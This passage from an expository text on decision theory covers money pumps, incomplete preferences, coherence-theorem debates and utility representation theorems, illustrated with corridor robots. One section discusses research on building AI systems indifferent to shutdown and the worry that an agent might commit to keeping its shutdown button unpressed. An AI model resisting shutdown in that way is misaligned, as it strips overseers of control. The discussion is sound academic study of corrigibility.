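The candidate now has the original contract and less money, and the dean can start again. The argument assumes that an agent who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up at least a small amount of something to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the agent must still be willing to do this after every earlier trade, and calls this way of combining two kinds of preference "far from uncontroversial".

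A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. The candidate would take A⁻ at the third offer, so accepting the second offer leads to A⁻, while refusing it means keeping C. Someone who prefers C to A will presumably also prefer C to A⁻, so the candidate would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, while refusing it means keeping A, so the candidate accepts the first offer, refuses the second and pays nothing. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2013) calls this the foresight response and offers a more elaborate pump to overcome it.

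Gustafsson overcomes it by putting the bribe first, in a scheme he devised with Wlodek Rabinowicz. The candidate again starts with A, and each offer comes only if they refuse the one before:

1. The dean offers A⁻ in exchange for A.
2. The dean offers B in exchange for A.
3. The dean offers C in exchange for A.

At the third offer, the candidate would take C. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to C, and since B ≻ C, the candidate would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, and since A⁻ ≻ B, the candidate pays the bribe at once. Refusing all three offers would have left them with A without paying, but foresight leads them to pay at the first offer. Since the trading ends there, the argument doesn't need to assume that the candidate would go on choosing rationally after a mistake.

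One possible reply is that the candidate should plan to refuse all three offers, but sticking to that plan would mean keeping A at the third offer while preferring C. Gustafsson rules this out with a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which what it is rational to choose now depends only on what the agent can still reach. Even without the principle, the plan requires the candidate to act against a strict preference, which seems a real drawback of having cyclic preferences.

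To establish full transitivity, Gustafsson also has to deal with ties. Suppose A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ∼ A. Make A slightly worse, so that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. If any such loss breaks a tie, then C ≻ A⁻, which gives the strict cycle A⁻ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A⁻. A similar argument applies to the coffee drinker. If a cent is enough to break the tie between neighbouring cups, a café could move a short-sighted drinker from C₀ to C₉₉₉ by paying a cent at each step, $9.99 in all. If the drinker dislikes the sweetest cup enough, the café could then charge $10 to return to C₀. Gustafsson acknowledges that the premise about ties may seem to assume part of what he wants to prove. His case for full transitivity also assumes completeness, though his argument against strict cycles does not.

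### Gaps in preference

An agent may fail to prefer either of two outcomes because it ranks them equal, or because it doesn't rank them at all. The second case is a gap, written x ∥ y, where neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds. An observer can't distinguish a gap from a tie by forcing the agent to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this as an objection to the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, since people comparing two alternatives generally have to pick one and can't say that the two are incomparable.

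The small-improvement test is meant to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley imagines an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent is indifferent, it should prefer the egg once a dollar is added to it, just as it would prefer eleven dollar bills to ten. If it still has no preference, it has a gap. An agent with a gap does not have to be insensitive to every improvement, and it might well prefer the egg if a million dollars were added.

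But the test depends on transitivity. Luce's coffee drinker prefers C₀ to C₁₀₀ but has no preference between C₅₀ and either of them. If we take C₅₀ and C₁₀₀ as the original options and C₀ as the improved version of C₁₀₀, the drinker's preferences appear incomplete, but by assumption the drinker is indifferent. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out exactly which rationality conditions the test needs to reveal incompleteness. Incompleteness and intransitivity can also occur together, as in the experimental data in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), which notes that the main alternative theories give up completeness or transitivity but not both.

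Economists have often defended completeness on the ground that people eventually make choices. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Savage saw the difficulty of telling indifference from incompleteness and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is automatically complete, because an agent can't strictly prefer each of two things to the other. But the gap in the egg owner's preferences then becomes a failure of transitivity. The plain egg counts as level with the album, and the album as level with the egg plus a dollar, even though the owner prefers the egg plus a dollar to the plain egg.

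In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that utility theory should do without the completeness axiom. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes him calling it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Petersen, in an abstract on PhilPeople, credits him with the claim that completeness is neither an accurate description of people nor a requirement of rationality. In one of Aumann's examples, a person chooses between a cup of cocoa and a lottery that gives either coffee or tea. They may prefer the cocoa if coffee is very likely, and the lottery if coffee is very unlikely. Completeness and the usual continuity assumption require an exact probability at which the person is indifferent. Aumann thought there might instead be a range of probabilities over which they have no preference either way, and it is hard to see what mistake such a person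 has made.

A common objection to completeness is that no agent has the time or memory to form an opinion about every possible pair of outcomes. Gustafsson replies that the agent only needs a method for ranking any two outcomes when it compares them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. This answers the objection, but it doesn't help when the agent compares two options carefully and still cannot rank them.

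A theorist who drops completeness from the list of axioms may still be assuming it. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) proves that a weak form of transitivity and two continuity conditions on preferences over lotteries together imply completeness.

### Two substitutes for a utility function

A Richter–Peleg function gives each outcome a number so that if x ≻ y then u(x) > u(y), and if x ∼ y then u(x) = u(y). The converses need not hold, so you can't tell from the numbers which outcomes the agent cannot compare. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2026) shows that when the outcomes are finite or countable, such a function exists exactly when no cycle of weak preferences includes a strict one. It can therefore exist even if the agent cannot compare some outcomes, but it cannot exist in Luce's coffee example,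 because the ties would again force every cup to have the same number.

The other substitute is a set of utility functions. The agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when every function in the set assigns x at least as high a number as y. If two of the functions order x and y oppositely, the agent's preferences don't rank x against y.

For example, suppose robot i has not decided whether to ignore robot j's delay (θ = 0) or count it equally with its own (θ = 1). Let u₁ and u₂ be the utility functions for θ = 0 and θ = 1, respectively.

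| Outcome | Minutes i loses | Minutes j loses | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω₁ (i goes alone) | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| ω₂ (both yield) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| ω₃ (j goes alone) | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| ω₄ (both go) | 10 | 10 | −10 | −20 | −30 |

Both functions rank ω₄ last and ω₂ above ω₃. The function u₁ ranks ω₁ above ω₃, and u₂ ranks them equally, so ω₁ ≻ ω₃. But u₁ ranks ω₁ above ω₂ and u₂ ranks it below, so ω₁ ∥ ω₂.

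We can confirm the gap by slightly improving ω₁. If j loses only 2.5 minutes in ω₁, the robot strictly prefers this to the original ω₁, because u₁ is still 0 and u₂ rises to −2.5. But u₂ is −2 for ω₂, so u₁ and u₂ still rank the improved ω₁ and ω₂ in opposite orders, and the gap remains. If j loses only 2 minutes, the two outcomes tie on u₂, and the robot prefers the improved ω₁ to ω₂ because its u₁ is higher.

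The last column, u₁ + u₂, is a Richter–Peleg function for the same preferences. A robot that maximises this sum will never pick an outcome when it strictly prefers another available one. But the sum is the same for ω₁ and ω₂, as if they were tied. If j loses 2.5 minutes, ω₁ rises to −2.5, as if the robot now preferred it to ω₂. One number per outcome is enough to make an acceptable choice, but we need the set to know which choices the robot's preferences leave open.

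Economists can also use data on large groups to look for gaps in people's preferences. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each alternative an upper and a lower utility, so that some alternatives cannot be compared. They show how aggregate choice data, combined with a suitable outside variable, can refute the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, and they apply the method to the 2018 elections in Ohio. According to Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, checking whether a single agent's choices fit an ordering becomes computationally hard once the ordering may have gaps.

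### Whether avoiding exploitation requires completeness

Writers on AI safety have often argued that advanced AI systems will behave as if they had utility functions. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent without a utility function is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. They conclude that a highly capable agent must have a utility function, because it would not pursue dominated strategies.

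Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. The theorems these writers usually cite, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, assume completeness as an axiom and do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem also concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

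Preferential gaps can expose an agent to money pumps. Suppose the agent prefers A to A⁻ and has a gap between B and each of them. It can swap A for B, then B for A⁻. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the agent ends up with A⁻ when it could have kept A. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has swapped A for B refuses A⁻ and keeps B.

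This policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose an agent turns down A to choose later between B and C. Suppose also that it strictly prefers B to C, but the policy forbids B because A ≻ B. Then A ≻ B ≻ C, so by transitivity both later options are worse than A, and an agent with foresight would not have turned A down.

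Gustafsson has a stronger pump in which the agent seems forced to pay. Let A ≻ A⁻ ≻ A⁻⁻ and B ≻ B⁻, with gaps between every version of A and every version of B. The agent starts with A, and each offer again comes only if it refuses the one before:

1. It can take A⁻.
2. It can take A⁻⁻.
3. It can take B.
4. It can take B⁻ or keep A.

At the last step the agent might accept or refuse the offer. Refusing B at step 3 therefore risks ending with B⁻ and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so a cautious agent takes B. At step 2 it might take A⁻⁻ or wait for B. Refusing A⁻ at step 1 therefore risks ending with A⁻⁻ and cannot lead to anything it prefers to A⁻, so the agent takes A⁻, though it could have kept A.

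Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. At step 4 the agent has turned down B, so it will not take B⁻. At step 2 it has turned down A⁻, so it will not take A⁻⁻. An agent that knows this at step 1 can see that refusing leads to A or B. It prefers A to A⁻ and does not rank B below A⁻, so by the same cautious reasoning it now refuses.

Gustafsson and Thornley's disagreement is about Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson thinks that once the agent has given up A, having done so should not affect what it does next. But this is a claim about what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking what capable artificial agents will do. A designer can make an agent remember what it turned down, whether or not rationality requires it. To avoid being money-pumped, an agent with cyclic preferences must also act against one of those preferences. The case against preferential gaps is therefore much weaker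 than the case against cyclic preferences.

John Wentworth and David Lorell reach the opposite conclusion in *Why Not Subagents?* Wentworth had earlier described an agent that never trades anchovy pizza for mushroom or the reverse, and had seen nothing wrong with it. He now thinks such an agent follows a dominated strategy. Suppose it has A and could swap it for B, then swap B for A⁺, an improved version of A. If it refuses every trade that one of its utility functions opposes, it will refuse the first swap and never get A⁺. Thornley replies in a comment on the post that this shows only that a short-sighted veto rule is bad, because an agent that looks ahead can make both swaps.

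In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen turns this defence into a set of theorems. His agent considers the plans it can still carry out, discards those it finds unacceptable, and picks any remaining plan that was not strictly worse than another plan available at an earlier choice. Petersen proves that this agent avoids both the pumps that would force it to lose and those that would only allow it to. The result requires that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict link, but they can be incomplete. He extends the result to uncertain events. For agents that reason backwards, these include events whose probability depends on what the agent plans to do.

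Wentworth objects that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. This is a serious worry for some purposes, such as Thornley's. Thornley wants to use preference gaps to build AI systems that have no preference about when humans shut them down, and an agent that commits to a plan for keeping the shutdown button unpressed would defeat the purpose. Petersen answers, in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that an agent choosing from {A, A⁺, B} might pick B today and A⁺ tomorrow, so picking B doesn't show that it prefers B to A⁺. This is right about the agent's preferences, but it tells us less about what the agent will do while carrying out a plan. Petersen agrees that gaps alone are not enough for safe shutdown, and Thornley's proposal adds further conditions.

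The economist Peter Hammond proves something closer to the theorem that Thornley says is missing. He shows that if an agent's behaviour in every decision tree can be explained as avoiding regrettable consequences wherever they are predictable, then its preferences are complete and transitive. Anyone who defends incomplete preferences has to reject this standard of explanation, and Thornley's policy suggests a reason to. Under that policy, the choice between B and A⁻ depends on whether the agent has already turned down A, which a preference between the remaining consequences cannot explain on its own. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley also concludes that an agent can choose rationally over time with incomplete preferences, using the example of someone who cannot compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari. He thinks the link between what an agent prefers and what it may rationally choose is subtler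 than theorists usually assume.

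## Constructing a utility function and knowing when none exists

If an agent's preferences over a finite set of outcomes are complete and transitive, we can construct a utility function by counting. Infinite sets need other methods, and some complete and transitive orderings of infinite sets have no utility function.

### Counting outcomes in a finite set

Suppose Ω is finite, and let u(x) be the number of outcomes y for which x ≽ y, including x itself. In the corridor, robot i weakly prefers ω₁ to all four outcomes, ω₂ to three, ω₃ to two and ω₄ only to itself. The counts are 4, 3, 2 and 1, which match the utilities in the table. Tied outcomes get equal utilities. For the agent in the lecture slides, which has two pairs of tied outcomes, the counts are 4, 4, 2 and 2, while the slides used 4, 4, 1 and 1.

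To prove that u represents ≽, we have to show that u(x) ≥ u(y) holds exactly when x ≽ y.

Suppose x ≽ y. If y ≽ z for an outcome z, then x ≽ z by transitivity. So every outcome counted for y is also counted for x, and u(x) ≥ u(y).

*When x ≽ y fails.* By completeness, y ≽ x, so y's count includes every outcome in x's count. It also includes y itself, which x's count leaves out. Hence u(y) > u(x). ∎

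The last step works only because the counts are finite, since adding one member to an infinite collection does not make it more numerous.

If we assign utilities by counting, adding an outcome can change the old numbers. Suppose the building's owner adds a passing bay, which creates a fifth outcome in which robot i loses 2 minutes. This outcome ranks between ω₂ and ω₃, so counting again raises ω₂ to 4 and ω₁ to 5. We could instead keep the old numbers and give the new outcome 2.5. Such a number always exists because between any two real numbers there is another.

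### Infinite lists

A set is countable if it is finite or if we can arrange its members in an infinite list x₁, x₂, x₃, …. The possible delays of 0, 1, 2, 3, … minutes form a countable set. A robot that prefers shorter delays ranks each delay above infinitely many others, so counting the outcomes ranked below each delay would give them all the same infinite utility.

We can repair the method by giving the outcomes on the list smaller and smaller weights and adding up the weights of those that are strictly worse than x:

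u(x) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ, summed over every n for which x ≻ xₙ

The weights ½, ¼, ⅛, … add up to 1, so u(x) is always a number from 0 to 1. If x ≽ y, every outcome worse than y is also worse than x, and u(x) ≥ u(y). If instead y ≻ x, then y's sum includes every weight in x's sum. It also includes the weight of x itself, which has some position k on the list, so u(y) is larger than u(x) by at least 2⁻ᵏ. ∎

For whole minutes this is unnecessary, because the delay with a minus sign is already a utility function. But suppose the robot also prefers not to scrape the wall, though only when two outcomes are equally fast. Let r be the number of minutes by which it is ahead of schedule, negative if it is late, where r can be any fraction. We can't add a fixed bonus to r for an unscraped wall, because however small the bonus is, some difference in time will be smaller. The weighted sum does work, because the outcomes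 are countable. We can list the fractions by the size of their numerators and denominators, and put the scraped and unscraped outcomes for each fraction next to each other. The order of the list need not match the order of preference, and different lists lead to different utility functions for the same preferences.

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, uses the other method, in which numbers stay fixed once assigned. He goes down a list of indifference classes and gives the mth class the number m if it ranks above all the earlier ones and −m if it ranks below them all. Otherwise, he gives it a fraction between the numbers of the earlier classes ranked immediately above and below it.

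### What the numbers leave open

Suppose u represents ≽. Another function v represents the same preferences exactly when v(x) = f(u(x)) for some function f that is strictly increasing on the values that u takes.

If u represents ≽ and f is strictly increasing, then v(x) = f(u(x)) also represents ≽, because v(x) ≥ v(y) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), which holds exactly when x ≽ y.

*Any v that represents ≽ has this form.* If u(x) = u(y), the agent is indifferent between x and y, and therefore v(x) = v(y). So we can define f without ambiguity by letting f(u(x)) be v(x). If u(x) > u(y), then x ≻ y, and therefore v(x) > v(y), which means that f is strictly increasing. ∎

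We could therefore use the function f to change robot i's utilities in the corridor from 4, 3, 2 and 1 to 1000, 7, 0 and −2, respectively, and they would still represent the same preferences. A statement about utilities is informative about the robot's preferences only if no such change affects whether the statement is true. Many natural statements fail this test. In the following table, robot j keeps its original utilities of 2, 3, 4 and 1.

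| Statement | i has 4, 3, 2, 1 | i has 1000, 7, 0, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| i ranks ω₂ above ω₃ | true | true |
| ω₁ is as far above ω₂ as ω₂ is above ω₃ | true (1 and 1) | false (993 and 7) |
| ω₁ has twice the utility of ω₃ | true | false |
| ω₄, the jam, has positive utility | true | false |
| The average utility of ω₁ and ω₄ is below that of ω₂ | true (2.5 and 3) | false (499 and 7) |
| i's utility for ω₁ equals j's for ω₃ | true (4 and 4) | false (1000 and 4) |
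| The robots' utilities have the same total in ω₁ and ω₂ | true (6 and 6) | false (1002 and 10) |

Only the statement about the ranking has meaning. We need to know how the robot ranks lotteries to give meaning to the statement about averages, which we might want to do if the robot faces a coin toss between ω₁ and ω₄. The last two statements compare one robot's utilities with the other's, and neither robot's ranking supports that comparison.

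Some statements about quantities still hold when u is replaced by an increasing function f(u). If a consumer's utility depends smoothly on the amounts of two goods, the rate at which they would trade one for the other is the ratio of the two marginal utilities. Replacing u by f(u) multiplies both marginal utilities by f′(u), which cancels in the ratio. This is why Hicks and Allen could rebuild the theory of demand on these rates.

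The uniqueness result requires complete preferences. For the robot that had not decided how much weight to put on j's delay, u₁ + u₂ and 2u₁ + u₂ are both Richter–Peleg functions, but only u₁ + u₂ gives ω₁ and ω₂ the same number.

### An ordering that no numbers fit

The list methods fail when Ω is too large to list. Dean points out that allowing lotteries produces such sets, because even two prizes give a different lottery for every probability between 0 and 1.

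The real numbers, which include all infinite decimals, are uncountable. Suppose we had a list of all the decimals whose digits after the point are only 1s and 2s. We could write another such decimal that differs from the first number on the list in its first digit, from the second number in its second digit, and so on. It would differ from every number on the list, so the list would be incomplete. The fractions, or rational numbers, are countable, although there is one between any two real numbers.

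Now return to the robot that ranks outcomes first by time and then by whether it has scraped the wall, but let r be any real number. An outcome is a pair (r, k), where k is 2 if the wall is unscraped and 1 if it is scraped. The set of outcomes is ℝ × {1, 2}, and the preferences are lexicographic, which means that they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same:

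- (r, 2) ≻ (r, 1) for every r;
- (s, 1) ≻ (r, 2) whenever s is greater than r.

These preferences are complete and transitive, but they have no utility function. Suppose there were one, u.

1. For each r, u(r, 2) is greater than u(r, 1), so there is an interval of numbers between them.
2. If s is greater than r, then u(s, 1) is greater than u(r, 2), so the whole interval for s lies above the whole interval for r. No two intervals overlap.
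3. Each interval contains a rational number. Choose one for each r, say the first that appears on some fixed list of the rationals.
4. Since the intervals do not overlap, different values of r get different rationals. We have now matched every real number with a rational number of its own, which is impossible, because the rationals are countable and the real numbers are not. ∎

The proof applies to every function u, including discontinuous functions and functions with no formula. With rational numbers in place of real numbers, the same preferences have a utility function, because countably many intervals can each contain a different rational.

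Textbooks often present lexicographic preferences over bundles of goods, and many say that the trouble comes from having to give a different number to every point of a space with several dimensions. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, proves that this is a mistake. He constructs preferences that strictly rank every two bundles and nonetheless have a utility function. We can see the same thing by reversing the robot's priorities. If it cares first about the wall and then about time, its preferences make just as many strict distinctions among the same outcomes, but one number is enough:

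u(r, k) = 2k + r / (1 + |r|)

The fraction increases with r and stays between −1 and 1, so every outcome with a scraped wall has a utility between 1 and 3, and every outcome with an unscraped wall has one between 3 and 5. This ordering requires only one jump in utility, from scraped to unscraped, while the original requires a separate jump for every real number.

Fishburn's second example has only one dimension. Suppose an agent ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero, the further the better, and prefers the positive number when two are equally far away. Then 0.3 ranks above −0.3 with nothing between them, and the same is true of every positive number in the range and its negative. A utility function would again need uncountably many separate jumps.

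### The exact condition

A complete and transitive relation ≽ on Ω has a utility function exactly when Ω has a countable subset Z such that, whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. Mandler traces the result to Georg Cantor in 1895 and credits the explicit statements to the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff in 1948 and the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) calls the condition Debreu separability and notes that every countable set satisfies it. When Ω is countable, we can let Z be Ω itself.

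The separating outcome z may be x or y itself. Dean also gives a stronger condition, which requires z to lie strictly between x and y. This condition is sufficient but not necessary for a utility function to exist. Even the corridor doesn't meet it, since no outcome lies strictly between ω₁ and ω₂.

To see why the exact condition suffices, list the members of Z as z₁, z₂, z₃, … and compare x with each of them. As in one of Mandler's proofs, give x a score of 2 against zₙ if x ≻ zₙ, 1 if the agent is indifferent, and 0 if zₙ ≻ x. Then let

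u(x) = Σ (score of x against zₙ) × 2⁻ⁿ

If x ∼ y, the two outcomes have the same scores and the same utility. If x ≻ y, then x never scores less than y. Some zₖ satisfies x ≽ zₖ ≽ y, and the agent cannot be indifferent in both places, since it would then be indifferent between x and y. So x scores more than y against zₖ, and u(x) is greater than u(y). ∎

The condition is also necessary. Suppose a utility function u exists. For each pair of rationals p < q, we put in Z one outcome whose utility lies between them, if there is one. These outcomes separate x from y whenever some outcome has a utility strictly between u(y) and u(x). The remaining pairs form gaps, where x ≻ y but no outcome has a utility strictly between theirs. The gaps don't overlap, and each contains a rational, so there are countably many. Adding an outcome at the edge of each gap to Z therefore keeps Z countable.

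In the robot's lexicographic preferences, no outcome ranks between (r, 1) and (r, 2), so Z would have to include at least one of the two for every real number r, which no countable set can do.

Gorno and Monteiro show that the condition is not equivalent to the existence of a numerical representation when preferences are incomplete. In a simple example from Fishburn, an agent prefers one real number to another only when it is larger by a whole number. Assigning each number itself as its utility gives a Richter–Peleg function, but no countable set separates every x from x + 1.

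Fishburn admits that his version of the condition lacks a "simple, intuitive interpretation". *Continuous Multi-Utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (Bosi, Daris and Zuanon, 2024) reports a stronger complaint by the economist John Chipman. He argued that countability has no intuitive appeal in economics, so it is odd to make the existence of utility depend on it. The complaint seems fair, since nobody would check whether an agent satisfies the condition by looking for Z. Economists usually assume instead a property that is easier to picture and implies the condition.

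### Continuous preferences

That property is continuity. Suppose Ω has a measure of distance between outcomes. Preferences are continuous if, whenever x ≻ y, the agent also strictly prefers every outcome close enough to x over every outcome close enough to y. Debreu's theorem states that if the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and Ω contains a countable set with members arbitrarily close to every outcome, then a continuous utility function represents them. The plane meets the requirement on Ω because the points with rational coordinates form a countable set with members arbitrarily close to every point.

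Suppose Ω is a convex region of ordinary space, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Dean's slides *Utility Maximization 2* prove that if preferences are continuous and x ≻ y, some outcome lies strictly between x and y in preference. Suppose none does. Then the midpoint of the segment from x to y ranks either at least as high as x or at least as low as y, so we can replace the corresponding end with it. Repeating this halves the segment each time, and the two ends converge to a single point z. By continuity, z ≽ x and y ≽ z, so y ≽ x, which contradicts x ≻ y.

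There is therefore always an outcome strictly between x and y in preference, and by continuity all the outcomes near it are too. Ω also contains a countable set with members arbitrarily close to every outcome, such as the points with rational coordinates if Ω is the plane. At least one member of that set therefore lies strictly between x and y. So the set can serve as Z, and a utility function exists. Finding a continuous one requires a further argument.

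Continuity rules out preferences that reverse after an arbitrarily small change. For example, the robot prefers (r, 2) to (r, 1), but if it is even slightly slower in the outcome with the unscraped wall, it prefers (r, 1). Continuity also rules out some preferences that a utility function can represent, such as those with a threshold. Suppose a robot has to catch a lift that leaves in exactly 5 minutes and doesn't care how early it arrives. A 5-minute delay is then as good as no delay, but one a millisecond longer is as bad as an hour. We can represent these preferences by assigning utility 1 to outcomes where the robot catches the lift and 0 to the others, but no continuous function represents them.

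Rader's theorem covers the robot that has to catch the lift. It requires only that preferences be continuous in one direction, for example that whenever x ≻ y, x also ranks above every outcome close enough to y. Dean's proof uses the same kind of sum as before. The spaces that Debreu's theorem covers have a countable list of open regions O₁, O₂, O₃, … from which we can build every other open region. Let u(x) be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every region Oₙ whose members are all strictly worse than x. If x ≻ y, then one of these regions contains y and only outcomes worse than x. That region adds to u(x) but not to u(y), because it contains y, which is not worse than itself.

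Continuity rules out no preferences on a finite set of outcomes, because no outcome has others arbitrarily close to it. A finite amount of spending data can't refute continuity either. Dean notes that, by Afriat's theorem, if any utility function without local satiation fits a finite set of purchases, then a continuous one does too. So continuity is better treated as a modelling assumption than as a discovery about an agent. The assumption is useful because a continuous utility function reaches a maximum on any closed and bounded menu in Euclidean space. If the menu isn't closed, there may be no best choice. For example, a robot that prefers shorter delays and can choose any delay greater than zero has no best option, because a shorter delay is always available.

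### The step that Debreu repaired in 1964

Continuous preferences can have discontinuous utility functions. Suppose a robot prefers shorter delays, and let its utility be −d for a delay d of up to 5 minutes and −d − 1 for a longer one. This function ranks delays correctly, but it drops by 1 just after 5 minutes. The values it skips form a half-open gap from −6 to −5, which includes −6 but not −5. We can close the gap by adding 1 to every utility below −5.

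An open gap, which includes neither of its endpoints, does not prevent a utility function from being continuous. If the only possible delays are up to 5 minutes or at least 10, then −d takes no value between −10 and −5, but it is still continuous because the set of delays has a gap in the same place.

To get a continuous utility function in general, Debreu needed what is now called the gap lemma, which says that we can always renumber the outcomes, keeping their order, so that every remaining gap is open. This is harder to prove than the example suggests, because there can be infinitely many half-open gaps, crowded together. They may even take up the whole length of the range of utilities, in which case closing them all would give every outcome the same number. According to a review of the book *Representations of preference orderings*, the lemma dates back to Debreu's 1954 chapter. His proof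 was incomplete, and he published a full one in 1964. The correction concerned the continuity of the utility function and did not affect the condition for one to exist.

Later writers have looked for easier proofs. *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* (Varma, 1989) proves continuity from the order of the real numbers alone, without using distances or arithmetic. *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma* (2010) starts from the textbook construction for countable sets and is short enough for an elementary course. *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders* (Estevan, 2020) proves a version for preferences with a fixed threshold of perception, like the coffee drinker's. This version removes the half-open gaps while keeping the size of the threshold constant.

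### Putting safety first on a grid

Strict priorities are common in instructions for machines, and they don't always prevent us from using a single number. Suppose robot i keeps a clearance c of 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres from people and loses d minutes, where d is a whole number from 0 to 10. It always prefers more clearance, whatever the delay, and when the clearance is equal it prefers less delay. There are 44 outcomes, and this function represents its preferences:

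u(c, d) = 11c − d

An extra metre of clearance adds 11, and the largest difference in delay subtracts only 10. For example, a clearance of 1 metre with the longest delay has utility 1, and no clearance with no delay has utility 0. Each of the 44 outcomes has a different whole number from −10 to 33 as its utility, and every number in that range is used, in the same way as two-digit numbers in base 11.

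On this grid the robot never gives up clearance to save time, even though the formula treats 1 metre of clearance as worth 11 minutes. But if someone uses the same formula outside the grid, clearance may no longer take priority. For example, if a blocked corridor causes a delay of 12 minutes, a clearance of 1 metre has utility −1, and the robot prefers to have no clearance and arrive on time.

If delays have no upper limit, no fixed weight on clearance is large enough, but we can compress the delays instead:

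u(c, d) = c + 1 / (1 + d)

The second term is always greater than 0 and at most 1, so an extra metre outweighs any difference in delay. This works even if d can be any real number from 0 up.

Measuring clearance more finely causes more serious trouble. With delays still between 0 and 10 whole minutes, one step in clearance has to be worth at least 11. The weight per metre therefore rises from 11 to 1,100 if the robot measures clearance to the nearest centimetre, and to 11,000 if it measures to the nearest millimetre. When clearance can be any real number from 0 to 3, no weight is large enough and no other formula works either. This is true even with only two possible delays, because the proof for the scraped wall applies with clearance in place of time. So only the higher-priority scale has to be coarse.

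Mandler proves that a utility function exists even for an infinite sequence of criteria in strict order of priority, as long as each has finitely many levels. For yes-or-no criteria, we can let a yes on the nth criterion add 3⁻ⁿ to the utility. All the later criteria together then add at most half as much, so they cannot outweigh it. Using 2⁻ⁿ would not work, because a no followed by all yeses would tie with a yes followed by all noes.

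A computer reaches its limits much sooner, because the usual 64-bit format for real numbers represents every whole number exactly only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. That is enough for fifteen criteria with eleven levels each, but not for sixteen. With sixteen, a program might treat two outcomes as equal when its designer meant to rank one above the other.

### When one number is not enough

When preferences have no utility function, a modeller can round the criterion that has priority. A robot's sensors distinguish only finitely many clearances anyway, so recording them to the nearest centimetre loses little. The intervals need to be fixed, because if the robot instead treats any two clearances within a centimetre of each other as equal, its indifference is no longer transitive, just as the coffee drinker's is not. But with fixed intervals, two nearly equal clearances can fall on different sides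 of a boundary, and that difference can decide the choice.

Another possibility is to replace the strict priority with a large but finite weight, such as 1,000 minutes per metre. The robot would then accept a delay of up to a minute to gain a millimetre of clearance. This changes its preferences, though often for the better. With a strict priority over a continuous scale, it would wait all day for an extra thousandth of a millimetre, which is unlikely to be what anyone who put safety first intended.

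If we do want to model the strict priority, we can use more than one number. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, represents utility as a vector, an ordered series of real numbers, and compares two vectors by the first component in which they differ. Every complete and transitive ordering can be represented this way. He also proves that one component is enough under an additional assumption he calls the Axiom of Substitution. The robot that dislikes scraping the wall needs only two components, r and k. Bosi and colleagues report that Chipman found utility easier to understand as a vector, and preferred the vector even when a single number would do.

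The general construction uses one yes-or-no question for each indifference class, which is whether the agent ranks x at least as high as the members of that class. If x ≻ y, then x gets a yes wherever y does and at least once where y gets a no, so x has the yes at the first question where their answers differ. But when there are uncountably many classes, the questions have to continue beyond any ordinary infinite list, and the theorem that guarantees a suitable order for them gives no way to find it. This makes the general result much less practical than the case with two or three components.

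Vectors can be short for finite sets. Mandler shows that n indifference classes require only as many yes-or-no criteria as there are binary digits in n − 1, so 20 criteria are enough for a million classes. Two are enough for robot i's ranking in the corridor. The first is whether it loses at most 1 minute, and the second is whether exactly one robot goes. Going alone meets both, both robots yielding meets only the first, yielding alone meets only the second, and a jam meets neither.

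With a vector, we lose some of the tools that make utility functions useful. We cannot differentiate a dictionary order or average it over risks in the usual way, and continuity becomes less clear. Knoblauch (2003) identifies two natural definitions of continuity for lexicographic representations and fully answers when a continuous representation exists under only one of them. A program choosing from a finite menu can still keep the options with the highest first component and use the second to break ties. If the first component is a precise measurement on a continuous scale, exact ties will be very rare, so the second component will hardly ever affect what the robot does.

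## Utilities for risky prospects

An agent that knows exactly what each option will lead to can choose using only a ranking of outcomes. Under risk, it chooses between lotteries over outcomes, and the ranking does not determine most of those choices.

### One ranking, two attitudes to risk

Two robots each rank the corridor outcomes by their own delay. The first, the linear robot, loses the same amount of utility for every minute of delay. The second, the deadline robot, has to reach a lift that leaves in 2 minutes.

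| Delay in minutes | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear robot, 1 − delay/10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
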